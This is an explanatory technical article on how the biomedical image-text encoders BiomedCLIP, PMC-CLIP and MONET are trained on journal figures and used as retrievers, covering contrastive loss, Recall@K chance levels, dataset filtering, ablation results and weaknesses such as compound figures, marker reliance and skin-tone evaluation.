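# Biomedical image-text encoders as retrievers for medical AI: BiomedCLIP, PMC-CLIP, MONET and their weaknesses

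## How image-text encoders are trained and used for search

A biomedical image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks that turns medical images and medical text into lists of numbers, so that an X-ray and a sentence describing it get similar lists. A computer can then compare the lists to search text with an image or images with text, and nobody has to label the images by hand first. PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and MONET are three such encoders, trained on figures and captions from journals and textbooks. Researchers now use such encoders as retrievers, the part of a system that searches a collection and returns the items closest to a query. Given a patient's X-ray, the encoder fetches existing reports that seem to fit it, and a second model writes an answer using those reports as part of its input. If the reports describe the wrong disease, the second model bases its answer on wrong evidence.

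All three encoders build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images and texts from the internet and described it as a simplified version of an earlier medical model, ConVIRT. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced ConVIRT in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, using X-rays and radiologists' reports on them.

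### Two encoders and one space

A CLIP-type model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which work separately until their outputs are compared. Radford and colleagues tried two types of image encoder, a convolutional network (ResNet-50 and larger versions) and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, up to a fixed limit, which was 76 for CLIP. Text beyond the limit has no effect on the result.

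The two networks produce outputs of different lengths. Each therefore ends in a linear projection, a multiplication by a learned matrix that brings the output to one common length. The resulting list of numbers is the embedding. No single number in it has an assigned meaning, and only comparisons between embeddings matter. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(I,T)=\frac{I\cdot T}{\|I\|\,\|T\|}$$

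Here $I$ is the image embedding and $T$ is the text embedding. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the numerator alone equals the cosine.

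### The training loss

Before training, the two encoders' embeddings are not aligned. Contrastive training aligns them by pulling the embeddings of a matching image and text together and pushing those of non-matching ones apart. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs and calculates the similarity of every image with every text, which gives N × N values. N of these belong to matching pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one matching text and 32,767 non-matching ones.

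The loss is the number that training tries to make small. CLIP-type models use one called symmetric InfoNCE, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, print in full. It rests on two probabilities for each pair i in the batch:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the i-th image and the j-th text, so $s_{ii}$ belongs to a true pair. The index j runs over all N members of the batch, exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and τ (tau) is a positive number called the temperature. $p_i$ is the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all the texts in the batch, and $q_i$ the probability of picking the right image for text i. The loss combines them over the whole batch:

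$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p_i+\log q_i\right)$$

Here log is the natural logarithm. The loss is called "symmetric" because it weights both directions equally, and the factor 1/(2N) turns the total into an average.

For example, in a batch of three image-text pairs, one image might have a similarity of 0.8 with its own text and 0.5 and 0.2 with the other two. At a temperature of 0.1, the calculation for $p_i$ is as follows.

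| Text | Similarity | Divided by τ = 0.1 | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.95 |
| Another image's | 0.5 | 5 | 148 | 0.05 |
| Another image's | 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 0.002 |

The correct text gets probability 0.95, so the loss for this image is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. If all three texts were equally similar to the image, the probability would be one third and the loss 1.10. After each batch, training adjusts both encoders slightly to lower the average loss. The formula counts every other text in the batch as wrong, even if it describes the image correctly. A correct description counted as wrong is called a false negative.

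The temperature, τ, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. With the same three similarities, the correct text would get a probability of only 0.44 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.01 it would get almost 1, and the model would learn almost nothing from the example. Temperature also strongly affects search. When Zhang and colleagues queried ConVIRT with written descriptions of chest abnormalities, 57.5% of the first ten images showed the right abnormality at τ = 0.1, compared with 21.0% at 0.01 and 31.0% at 1. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07.

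Other ways of learning from the same pairs work less well for search. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly, and matching whole texts to images was far more efficient. The ConVIRT experiments included a baseline that classified each image and text as a real or fake pair. It came within about a point of ConVIRT on a pneumonia classification test. In text-to-image search, however, only 15.5% of its first five results were right, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, while ConVIRT reached 60.0%. An image encoder can therefore be good at classification and still be part of a nearly useless retriever. Zhang and colleagues suspected that images and text stay misaligned without a loss on the similarity itself.

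### Searching a collection

After training, search takes four steps:

1. Run every item in the collection through the encoder for its type, once, and store the embeddings.
2. Run the query through the encoder for its own type.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query and each stored embedding, and sort the items by it.
4. Return the first K items, where K is a number the designer chooses.

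The first step takes the most computation, but it only needs repeating when the collection or the encoder changes. For very large collections, software usually finds the nearest embeddings approximately, without computing every similarity.

The search returns K items even if nothing in the collection fits the query. The similarity score ranks the candidates but does not give the probability that the top one is right. Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedProbCLIP* that an ordinary embedding cannot represent uncertainty about a match because it is a single point. They instead represent each image and each report as a probability distribution with a mean and a spread.

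In image-to-text search, the query is an image and the collection holds text, as when a doctor uses an X-ray to find reports. In text-to-image search, a doctor types "large pleural effusion on the right" (fluid around the lung) and gets X-rays. Both are types of cross-modal retrieval. Zero-shot classification resembles image-to-text search, but the collection is a short list of written class names, such as "a chest X-ray with pneumonia", and the one nearest to the image becomes its label.

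Image-to-image search needs only the image encoder. It can still return text, because the images it finds may have captions or reports attached. Zhang and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to match 980 hospital X-rays to similar published ones, so that an outside model could analyse the public images in place of the private ones. However, the InfoNCE loss above never compares two images with each other, so their similarity is a by-product of matching each to text. Training directly on image pairs seems to help. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) describes fine-tuning BiomedCLIP (training it further) on pairs of images from related case reports, which improved retrieval in every category of imaging type, anatomy and diagnosis tested.

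### Recall@K and its chance level

The standard score for cross-modal retrieval is Recall@K, the share of queries whose correct match is among the first K results. R@1 is the strictest case, where the correct match must come first. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to embed all N images and N reports in a test set, compute every image-report similarity, and count how often the correct match appears in the top one, five or ten results.

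A Recall@K figure means little without the size of the collection, because a retriever that picks K items at random finds the one correct item with probability K divided by the number of items. *Benchmarking Robustness of Contrastive Learning Models for Medical Image-Report Retrieval* (Deanda, Masupalli and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on 994 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays with their hospital reports. With 994 reports, chance level is about 0.5% for Recall@5 and 10% for Recall@100. The original CLIP, which had no medical specialisation, scored 0.57% and 10.07%, about the same as guessing.

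The same calculation gives a chance Recall@5 of 0.0007% on the 725,739 figure-caption pairs that Zhang and colleagues held back for testing BiomedCLIP, so a score of 50% on that set is not comparable to 50% on 994 reports. Chance can also differ between search directions within one test set, because an examination may include several images but only one report. Elallaf and colleagues give random baselines for Recall@5 of 0.28% for image-to-text search and 0.46% for text-to-image search.

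Recall@K also counts only the original partner as correct, even though two radiologists may describe the same finding in different words and two patients may have the same finding. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval* (2025) criticises the measure for counting a clinically correct report as an error when it is not the expected text. Some studies therefore use precision, the share of the first K results that belong to the right category. The ConVIRT percentages above are precision scores from a collection with eight equally common abnormalities, so chance is 12.5% for any K.

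### Captions, reports and generated answers

PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP learned from captions, but a medical retriever often has to find reports, which are a different kind of text. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how its reports were produced. A radiologist dictates one report for a whole examination, which often includes a frontal and a side view. The radiologist knows why the doctor ordered the examination and has earlier images at hand. A sample of the reports averaged about 145 words, and many reports have headed sections. The example that Deanda and colleagues reproduce opens with the patient's history and the earlier X-rays used for comparison. The "Findings" section covers the lungs, heart and bones, and notes that there is no collapsed lung and no fluid around the lungs. The "Impression" section gives the conclusion,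 an opacity behind the heart that is probably a partly collapsed area of lung but possibly pneumonia.

Unlike a clinical report, a journal caption explains the point that an author chose the image to illustrate, and its readers also have the article. In *No Tokens Wasted*, Sun, Lozano and colleagues (2025) found that captions in a collection of six million biomedical figures averaged 127 tokens, so the typical caption is not much shorter than a report. They also note that important descriptive detail often appears only in the body of the article. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captions may not cover a patient's conditions as fully as clinical reports do. A report lists what is absent and what has changed since the previous exam, which a caption seldom needs to do. Some of a report's content is not in the image, so no encoder could confirm from a single X-ray that an opacity is "unchanged".

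Retrieval-augmented generation means producing text with a model that receives retrieved documents along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages and embedded each one. For every question, it found the nearest passages, joined them to the question and passed the result to a language model, the generator. Its retriever also had two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. The researchers kept the passage encoder fixed while they trained the rest, because changing it would have required rebuilding the index of embeddings repeatedly.

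*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as attractive for medicine because language models produce plausible but false statements and their knowledge stops at the end of training. The generator can base its answer on retrieved documents, which the reader can check, and a hospital can add documents without retraining anything. Many systems also put a re-ranker between the retriever and the generator to reorder the retrieved documents. When the query is a medical image, an image-text encoder serves as the retriever and the documents are typically reports.

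The generator can answer some questions from what it learned in training, so a correct answer does not prove that the retrieval worked. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

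## How PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP were built from journal figures

PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP both learned from PubMed Central (PMC), the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles. It holds millions of figures with expert-written captions, which researchers can use without access to patient records. However, many of the figures are charts or diagrams, and many others are compound figures, in which several panels share one caption. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) discarded 97% of the figures they collected for PMC-CLIP and split the rest into panels. Zhang and colleagues kept almost all of the figures they collected for BiomedCLIP and left the compound ones whole.

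### PMC-OA, the data behind PMC-CLIP

In September 2022 Lin and colleagues extracted 12,211,907 figure-caption pairs from 2,478,267 open-access papers. They kept only pairs whose captions contained a word from a list of diagnostic procedures. They then used an image classifier to score each remaining figure against 28 figure types, and kept those with "Medical" among the top four. This left 381,096 figures. The procedure came from *MedICaT* (2020), which describes an earlier dataset of 217,060 medical figures. The pipeline in *MedicalNarratives* (2025) later removed a similar share, cutting 23.6 million figures to 1.03 million.

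Keywords are a crude filter because a caption can describe a medical image without using any word on the list. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared MedICaT's keyword matching with human judgements of which figures were medical in *MedPMC*. Keyword matching reached an F1 score of 61.7 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of selected figures that are medical with the share of medical figures that are selected. A language model trained on captions and the sentences that mention each figure reached 93.2. PMC-OA's image classifier would have removed many of the wrongly selected figures, but it could not recover those the keywords had missed.

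Lin and colleagues checked a sample of around 300 of the remaining figures and estimated that about 80% were compound. To separate the panels, they trained a neural network to draw a box around each one, using examples from 2,069 compound figures that annotators had separated by hand for MedICaT. On the MedICaT figures held back for testing, 93% of the network's boxes were correct and it found 94% of the panels. Lin and colleagues then ran the image classifier again to remove charts that had shared a figure with medical images. This left 1,646,592 subfigures from 378,717 figures, an average of 4.3 per caption. In this version, which they named PMC-OA Beta, each subfigure still had the caption of the whole figure.

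The detector may have performed worse on the rest of the archive than on MedICaT, an estimated 72% of which is radiology images. In *Open-PMC-18M*, Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues (2025) took a detector trained only on MedICaT and tested it on ImageCLEF 2016, a separate benchmark of compound figures, where its F1 score was 64.9. Their own detector, trained on 500,000 artificial compound figures, scored 73.6.

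The last stage was to match each subfigure with its own part of the caption, called a subcaption. If a caption reads "(A) CT before treatment. (B) CT after treatment", panel A should get only the first sentence. Lin and colleagues used an existing tool to split the captions, but it worked on only 239,905 of them, or 63%. These yielded 898,467 subcaptions for 1,003,911 subfigures. To match subcaptions to subfigures, they trained a CLIP-type model on PMC-OA Beta and fine-tuned it on the hand-matched MedICaT examples. Its matches were correct 73% of the time on held-out MedICaT figures. The other 642,681 subfigures kept the full caption.

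If the 73% held across the whole dataset, about 270,000 subfigures would have a subcaption that belongs to a different panel. Other subfigures kept the caption of their entire compound figure, so roughly half of PMC-OA's images would have text that is wrong or only partly about them. The true share could be higher. Kim and colleagues tested PMC-OA's splitting and matching method on newly annotated figures and compared the resulting subcaptions with those people had marked. The method's F1 score was 48.5, compared with 81.4 for a multimodal language model they had trained for the task. The F1 score also counts errors in splitting the caption, so it is not directly comparable to the 73%.

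### PMC-15M, the data behind BiomedCLIP

Zhang and colleagues downloaded 4.4 million articles in June 2022 and extracted every figure with its caption. They dropped only articles that had no figure references or had faulty files. The resulting dataset, PMC-15M, has 15,282,336 figure-caption pairs from more than 3 million articles. They used 13.9 million pairs for training and about 13,600 for validation, to compare designs during development. The 725,739 pairs mentioned earlier are a separate test set.

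PMC-15M has no medical filter, so it also contains statistical charts, tables and flow diagrams. Zhang and colleagues see this variety as a strength. They write that BiomedCLIP's training data included no more radiology images than MIMIC-CXR contains, which would be at most one for every 40 pairs. Kim and colleagues sampled 432 single-panel images from BIOMEDICA, an unfiltered collection of 24 million pairs from the same archive, and found that 80.3% were not medical. Charts and graphs alone made up 42%. PMC-15M probably has a similar mix.

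About half of the images in PMC-15M are compound figures. Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline that split these figures, matched the letters printed on the panels with those in the captions, and collected article sentences that mention each figure. It produced 46 million image-text pairs, but they used these only to estimate how common each type of image was. They trained BiomedCLIP on the unsplit figures.

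### The two models

The encoders share a text model but differ in most other respects.

| | PMC-CLIP | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1.65 million | 13.9 million |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Image encoder's starting weights | Random | Trained on ImageNet |
| Text encoder | PubMedBERT | PubMedBERT |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
| Loss | Contrastive and masked-word | Contrastive |
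| Batch size | 128 | About 4,000 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 100 | 32 |

PubMedBERT is a language model trained on biomedical articles. Its vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens comes from those articles, so it keeps more medical terms whole than a general vocabulary, which breaks many of them into fragments. BiomedCLIP accepts up to 256 tokens of text, enough to fit 90% of PMC captions in full. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters. It divides images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. ImageNet is a large set of labelled everyday photographs.

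PMC-CLIP adds a second task to the contrastive training described earlier. During training, Lin and colleagues hid 15% of the words in each caption, and the model had to predict them. A small additional network, the fusion module, received the image embedding together with the text encoder's output for every token and produced the predictions. In a caption such as "CT shows a [hidden word] in the left kidney", the image can help to settle whether the word is "cyst" or "stone". The total loss is

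$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{masked}}$$

where the second term is small when the model gives the hidden words a high probability. The fusion module serves for this task and for answering questions about images. Searching by embedding requires only the two encoders.

The contrastive task also differed because PMC-CLIP had to pick the right caption for each image from a batch of 128, and BiomedCLIP from a batch of about 4,000. A larger batch makes the task harder and usually teaches finer distinctions, but it also contains more false negatives, which are captions that fit the image but are treated as wrong. If one caption in a thousand fit a given image as well as its own does, a batch of 128 would contain such a caption for about one image in eight, and a batch of 4,000 would contain about four per image.

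Some results published under the name PMC-CLIP come from a different model. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested a version of OpenAI's CLIP with the larger ViT-L/14 image encoder, further trained on PMC-OA and another set of radiology figures.

### What improved BiomedCLIP

Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of a design to measure its effect. They scored each version by retrieval on the validation pairs, where random guessing would give an R@1 of less than 0.01%. The table shows image-to-text scores, and text-to-image scores were up to 1.6 points lower.

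| Version | Epochs | R@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-type text encoder, 77 tokens | 8 | 64.5 |
| PubMedBERT, 77 tokens | 8 | 69.0 |
| PubMedBERT, 256 tokens | 8 | 73.5 |
| Same design, longer training | 32 | 82.9 |
| Same, with 384-pixel images | 32 | 84.6 |

Switching to PubMedBERT added 4.5 points. The earlier text encoder started from random weights and used a general vocabulary, while PubMedBERT was already trained on language and had a biomedical vocabulary, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of biomedical text from the benefit of language training in general. Raising the caption limit from 77 to 256 tokens added another 4.5 points. The shorter limit can cut off the descriptions of all the later panels in a long caption for a compound figure.

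Zhang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's CLIP further on PMC-15M, keeping its general vocabulary and 77-token limit. Its score rose from 11.8% to 81.6%, only 1.3 points below BiomedCLIP's. Most of BiomedCLIP's advantage over CLIP on journal captions therefore comes from training on journal captions, and the biomedical text encoder and longer limit add relatively little once the starting model is good.

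A larger image encoder also improved retrieval. After 8 epochs of training, R@1 was 69.5% with a 22-million-parameter encoder, 71.9% with 39 million parameters and 73.5% with 86 million. Starting from ImageNet weights made almost no difference to retrieval (82.9%, against 83.2% from random weights), but Zhang and colleagues still used ImageNet weights because results on other tasks were more stable.

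Increasing the image size from 224 to 384 pixels raised R@1 from 82.9% to 84.6%, but it nearly doubled the training time and worsened zero-shot classification on all five datasets tested.

| Dataset | Original image size | Score at 224 pixels | Score at 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue (PCam) | 96 | 73.4 | 67.2 |
| Lung tissue (LC25000) | 768 | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| Colon tissue (LC25000) | 768 | 93.0 | 87.4 |
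| Lung tumour tissue (TCGA-TIL) | 500 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 500 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| Mean | | 75.5 | 70.4 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that enlarging the tiny PCam images to 384 pixels may have added noise. That cannot explain the results on the other four datasets, whose images were already larger than 384 pixels. The largest drop, ten points, was on one of those four. The score on chest X-rays hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues chose 224 pixels for the final model.

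Batch size showed the same pattern. In 40-epoch runs, increasing the batch from about 4,000 to about 64,000 after the eighth epoch raised R@1 from 84.0% to 87.3%, but Zhang and colleagues saw no gain on other tasks from batches larger than 4,000. So two changes that clearly improved caption retrieval either left classification no better or made it worse. A high score for matching journal captions is weak evidence that an encoder will do well on other images and text, as a hospital would need it to.

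Some of BiomedCLIP's retrieval score may not reflect medical content. An encoder could find the right pair among thousands by matching a figure with panels labelled A to H to a caption that runs to "(H)", or a bar chart to a caption that mentions error bars. None of the ablations tested how much BiomedCLIP relies on such clues.

### What improved PMC-CLIP

Lin and colleagues ran their ablations on 2,000 image-text pairs from ROCO, a set of single-panel radiology figures from the same archive, after removing ROCO's images from their training data. Choosing at random among the 2,000 candidates would give an R@1 of 0.05%.

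Matching subfigures to subcaptions probably improved retrieval, but only slightly. In image-to-text search, Recall@1 rose from 30.4% with PMC-OA Beta to 31.4% with the final PMC-OA. In text-to-image search, it rose by 0.1 points, or two queries out of 2,000. With a test this small, chance alone could easily move a score by a point. However, Recall@10 rose more, by 1.7 and 3.3 points, and all six scores improved. Errors in the matching may have kept the benefit small.

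The masked-word loss added more. These scores are averages over the two search directions.

| Training | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 25.53 | 53.48 | 64.64 |
| With masked words predicted from text alone | 29.17 | 57.55 | 68.26 |
| With masked words predicted from text and image | 29.72 | 59.74 | 70.79 |

Almost all of the gain in R@1 came from training the model to predict hidden words, even without the image. Lin and colleagues describe the text-only version as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

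The two experiments probably share a run. The averages for PMC-OA Beta in the data experiment are 29.17, 57.55 and 68.26, identical to the "text alone" row above, and three scores from separately trained models would be unlikely to match to the second decimal. If the run is shared, the step from the second row to the third may combine a change in the data with a change in the loss, and either could be responsible for the improvement. The data experiment also appears to contain another error, because it gives identical scores and an identical size for models trained on ROCO and on MedICaT, although Lin and colleagues elsewhere describe these as datasets of 81,000 and 217,000 images. The benefit of the masked-word loss as a whole, about four points, is large enough that these problems do not put it in doubt.

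### Whether splitting compound figures helps

When a compound figure is left whole, the encoder produces a single embedding for, say, a chest X-ray, a tissue sample and a survival curve, and that embedding has to match a caption about all three. Splitting the figure solves only part of the problem if every panel keeps the full caption, because the encoder then learns to place the X-ray near a description of the tissue sample. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise both approaches for these reasons in *From Panel to Pixel*.

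The more common problem is that an image's own caption contains text about something else. False negatives, where panels that share a caption are treated as mismatches, are rarer because both panels would have to appear in the same batch of 128 items drawn at random from 1.65 million.

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues tested splitting on a large scale. They trained one model on 6 million mostly compound figures and another on the 18 million medical panels cut from those figures, pairing each panel with its figure's full caption. Both models had the same architecture as BiomedCLIP. The table gives Recall@200 for image-to-text search on three collections from outside PMC.

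| Test collection | Whole figures | Split figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with reports (MIMIC-CXR) | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Microscopy (Quilt) | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Retinal images (DeepEyeNet) | 17.2% | 19.6% |

Text-to-image search followed the same pattern, and the average over all six scores rose only from 21.2% to 21.6%. Splitting figures without writing new captions improved retrieval somewhat for microscopy and retinal images but worsened it for chest X-rays. Zero-shot classification improved more, with average F1 rising from 30.3 to 36.7 in radiology and from 46.4 to 51.0 in microscopy. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of splitting, because the second model had three times as many examples and an extra filter had removed non-medical panels.

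Better captions may matter more than better splitting of figures into panels. Kim and colleagues repeated another team's training of an encoder on BIOMEDICA, changing only the data. They replaced 24 million mostly unfiltered image-text pairs with 11 million filtered ones, including 7.3 million panels with their own subcaptions. Average AUROC on 26 classification benchmarks rose by 7.1 points. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50 points and a perfect model gets 100.) The experiment shows that the quality of the pairs matters, but not how much of the gain came from removing charts and how much from matching the captions.

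Newer projects take this further. Yuan and colleagues used a general vision-language model to assign parts of the caption to panels, and then to the regions that arrows and boxes point to. They inspected 2,000 images and found that about 80% of the compound figures had been split correctly, so this step remains unreliable even with newer tools. *BioLoom* (2026) describes labelling each panel separately, because a single figure can contain a microscopy image, a plot and a schematic.

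### Weaknesses that the data could cause

Low resolution makes compound figures a bigger problem. More than 75% of the images in PMC-15M are larger than 336 pixels, and BiomedCLIP shrinks them all to 224. In a three-by-three figure, each panel ends up about 75 pixels wide, or fewer than five of the encoder's patches across. A small lung nodule or a thin line of air around the lung could disappear while the caption still mentions it. PMC-CLIP has the same 224-pixel limit but applies it to each panel separately, so its training images kept more detail. Zhang and colleagues list both the unsplit figures and the low resolution among BiomedCLIP's limitations. In their ablation, however, larger images did not improve chest X-ray classification, so resolution alone may not explain the model's weaknesses.

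Journal figures also contain arrows, circles and letters that hospital images normally lack. Authors add these marks to guide the reader, and captions refer to them. Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2024) tested whether BiomedCLIP responds to such marks in *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*. They took chest X-rays in which radiologists had located the abnormalities, drew a thin red arrow, box or circle at each location, and measured zero-shot classification. The results on the 446 test images from one dataset, PadChest-GR, were as follows.

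| Image shown to BiomedCLIP | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unmarked X-ray | 0.621 |
| Cropped to the abnormality | 0.744 |
| With an arrow | 0.726 |
| With a box | 0.768 |
| With a circle | 0.775 |
| With a circle, also mentioned in the text | 0.791 |

Markers helped most with small abnormalities. They also helped on two other datasets, but hardly at all in telling malignant from benign lung nodules, where the best score was 0.568. Denner and colleagues attribute the effect to the markers in journal figures. Their experiment supports this but does not prove it, because they did not compare BiomedCLIP with a similar encoder trained on figures without markers. The markers were also in or near the right place, so they gave the model information missing from an unmarked X-ray. The experiment did not test whether circling healthy tissue would make BiomedCLIP report a disease.

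The low score on unmarked X-rays is more worrying for a retriever. Much of BiomedCLIP's training may have taught it to match diagnoses to images in which someone had already marked the abnormality. When a doctor searches with a new X-ray, it usually has no arrow pointing to the abnormality. If the abnormality is small, the embedding may mostly reflect the general appearance of the chest, and the search would return reports for patients whose X-rays look similar overall.

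Journal figures also differ from hospital images in the cases they show. Authors publish images to make a point, and Kim and colleagues note that published figures may favour unusual cases, clear images and obvious findings. The equipment and patients may also differ from those in routine images. Lin and colleagues report that 54% of the patients in PMC-OA are male, but a balance between the sexes does not mean that the mix of diseases is realistic. A hospital's collection contains many normal examinations and common, mild findings. An encoder trained on few of these might rank nearly normal X-rays poorly, even if it easily separates a textbook pneumonia from a textbook pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung).

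Captions can also contain facts that the image does not show, such as a laboratory result, the patient's history or the final diagnosis after surgery. Contrastive training still pushes the encoder to link these facts to the image. This can be useful when the link is real, as when a certain pattern on a CT scan usually means a certain disease. But the encoder can also learn to associate an appearance with the diagnosis most often published with it, and a retriever would then rank reports of that diagnosis above reports of more common ones.

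## MONET, an encoder for finding concepts in skin images

MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) is a CLIP-type encoder for dermatology. Its developers designed it to score how strongly a concept such as "ulcer" appears in a picture of skin, not to fetch reports. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), the team came from the University of Washington and Stanford University and published the model in *Nature Medicine*. In *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, the developers explain that they use MONET to inspect other medical AI systems, not to diagnose patients directly.

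### Training data and model

The developers searched PubMed Central for dermatology terms and downloaded 496,510 articles containing 3,172,490 figures. To remove charts, diagrams, X-rays and other unrelated images, they sorted the figures into 400 clusters by appearance. They looked at 50 figures from each cluster and discarded the clusters with non-dermatology images. After three rounds of this, 50,265 figures (1.6%) remained. Another 55,285 images came from 55 medical textbooks. Textbook PDFs do not record which caption belongs to which image, so software matched each image to the nearest text that looked like a figure legend.

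MONET's 105,550 training pairs are less than 1% of the number BiomedCLIP trained on. However, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Derm1M*, put the number of skin-related pairs in PMC-15M, BiomedCLIP's training set, at only about 20,000, so MONET probably saw around five times as many skin images.

MONET uses the CLIP ViT-L/14 architecture, whose image encoder is a large Vision Transformer with patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Training started from OpenAI's weights and took 1 hour and 40 minutes on six GPUs. MONET keeps CLIP's limit of 77 text tokens. If a caption was too long, the developers repeatedly halved its number of sentences, keeping the earlier ones, until it fit, so MONET was not trained on the later parts of long captions.

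The model card, *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, rules out any deployed use and advises against image search without thorough testing on the kind of images involved. Most of this text comes from CLIP's model card, so the warnings are based on tests of CLIP. They still matter because one study of deliberate attacks uses a retriever called MONET for chest X-rays, which MONET's developers removed from their training data.

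### How MONET scores a concept

To score an image for "ulcer", MONET compares it with two sentences. The concept prompt is "This is skin image of ulcer" and the reference prompt is the same sentence without the last word. The score is

$$p=\frac{\exp(s_c/\tau)}{\exp(s_c/\tau)+\exp(s_r/\tau)}$$

where $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the concept prompt, $s_r$ is its similarity to the reference prompt, and τ is the temperature learned in training. The reference removes the effect of the words that both sentences share. For example, if τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.25 and 0.23, the score is 0.88. If the two similarities are equal, it is 0.5, and if $s_c$ falls to 0.22, it is 0.27.

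The wording of a text prompt affects its similarity to an image, so the developers averaged over several terms for the same concept and several sentence templates. They used three templates for ordinary photographs and two for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

A score of 0.88 means only that adding the word "ulcer" made the sentence fit the image better, not that there is an 88% chance of an ulcer. The scores are useful for ranking images, but turning them into yes-or-no labels requires labelled examples to choose a cut-off. MONET is a "retriever" in the sense that sorting a collection by its score for one concept is a form of text-to-image search. A user can type any concept, including one that nobody has labelled.

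### Accuracy on labelled photographs

The developers tested MONET on SkinCon, a dataset in which dermatologists marked 48 concepts on skin photographs. They used 1,645 images and the 21 concepts that appeared in at least 30 of them. The preprint gives these results:

| Model | Mean AUROC | Concepts with AUROC above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.766 | 19 of 21 |
| CLIP | 0.692 | 9 of 21 |
| ResNet-50 trained on SkinCon labels | 0.692 | 11 of 21 |

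MONET started out as a copy of CLIP, so the comparison with CLIP is good evidence that the dermatology training helped. The comparison with the supervised ResNet-50 is weaker because the developers had only about 1,050 images to train the ResNet-50 on after setting aside others for validation and testing. For the rarest concepts, only about 19 of those training images were positive examples. A supervised model with more labels could well do better.

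The claim also became more modest on publication. The preprint's abstract says that MONET outperformed supervised models. The code repository of suinleelab, the developers' research group, cites the *Nature Medicine* article and says MONET performs "competitively" with them. The Allen School article calls the results "comparable" and adds that the supervised models learned from small datasets. The lead of 0.074 should therefore count as a preprint result. All the versions support the claim that MONET, without any concept labels, does about as well as a model trained on a small labelled set.

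The other 27 SkinCon concepts were too rare to test. For dermoscopic images, dermatologists checked the top results for individual concepts. This can show whether those results are correct, but not how many relevant images the search missed.

Even perfect concept scores would leave out some diagnostic information. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, predicted nine disease categories from the 48 SkinCon concepts, using 20,411 records with concepts from experts' labels or captions. Their best concept-based model reached an AUROC of 0.856, while a similar model using embeddings from a general image encoder reached 0.891. They could drop up to 18 concepts without a significant loss in AUROC, which means many of the concepts overlap.

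### Results by skin tone

Dermatology models often perform worse on dark skin, possibly because few of their training images show it. The developers divided the test photographs into three groups by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale from very light to very dark. The groups contained 717 images of types I–II, 607 of types III–IV and 283 of types V–VI. The preprint reports even performance across all three.

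With 283 images, the test could have missed quite large differences for individual concepts. A concept with 30 positive images in the whole test would have about five in the dark-skin group if they were spread evenly. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.77 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.24 with five positives in the group, and still about ±0.10 with 30.

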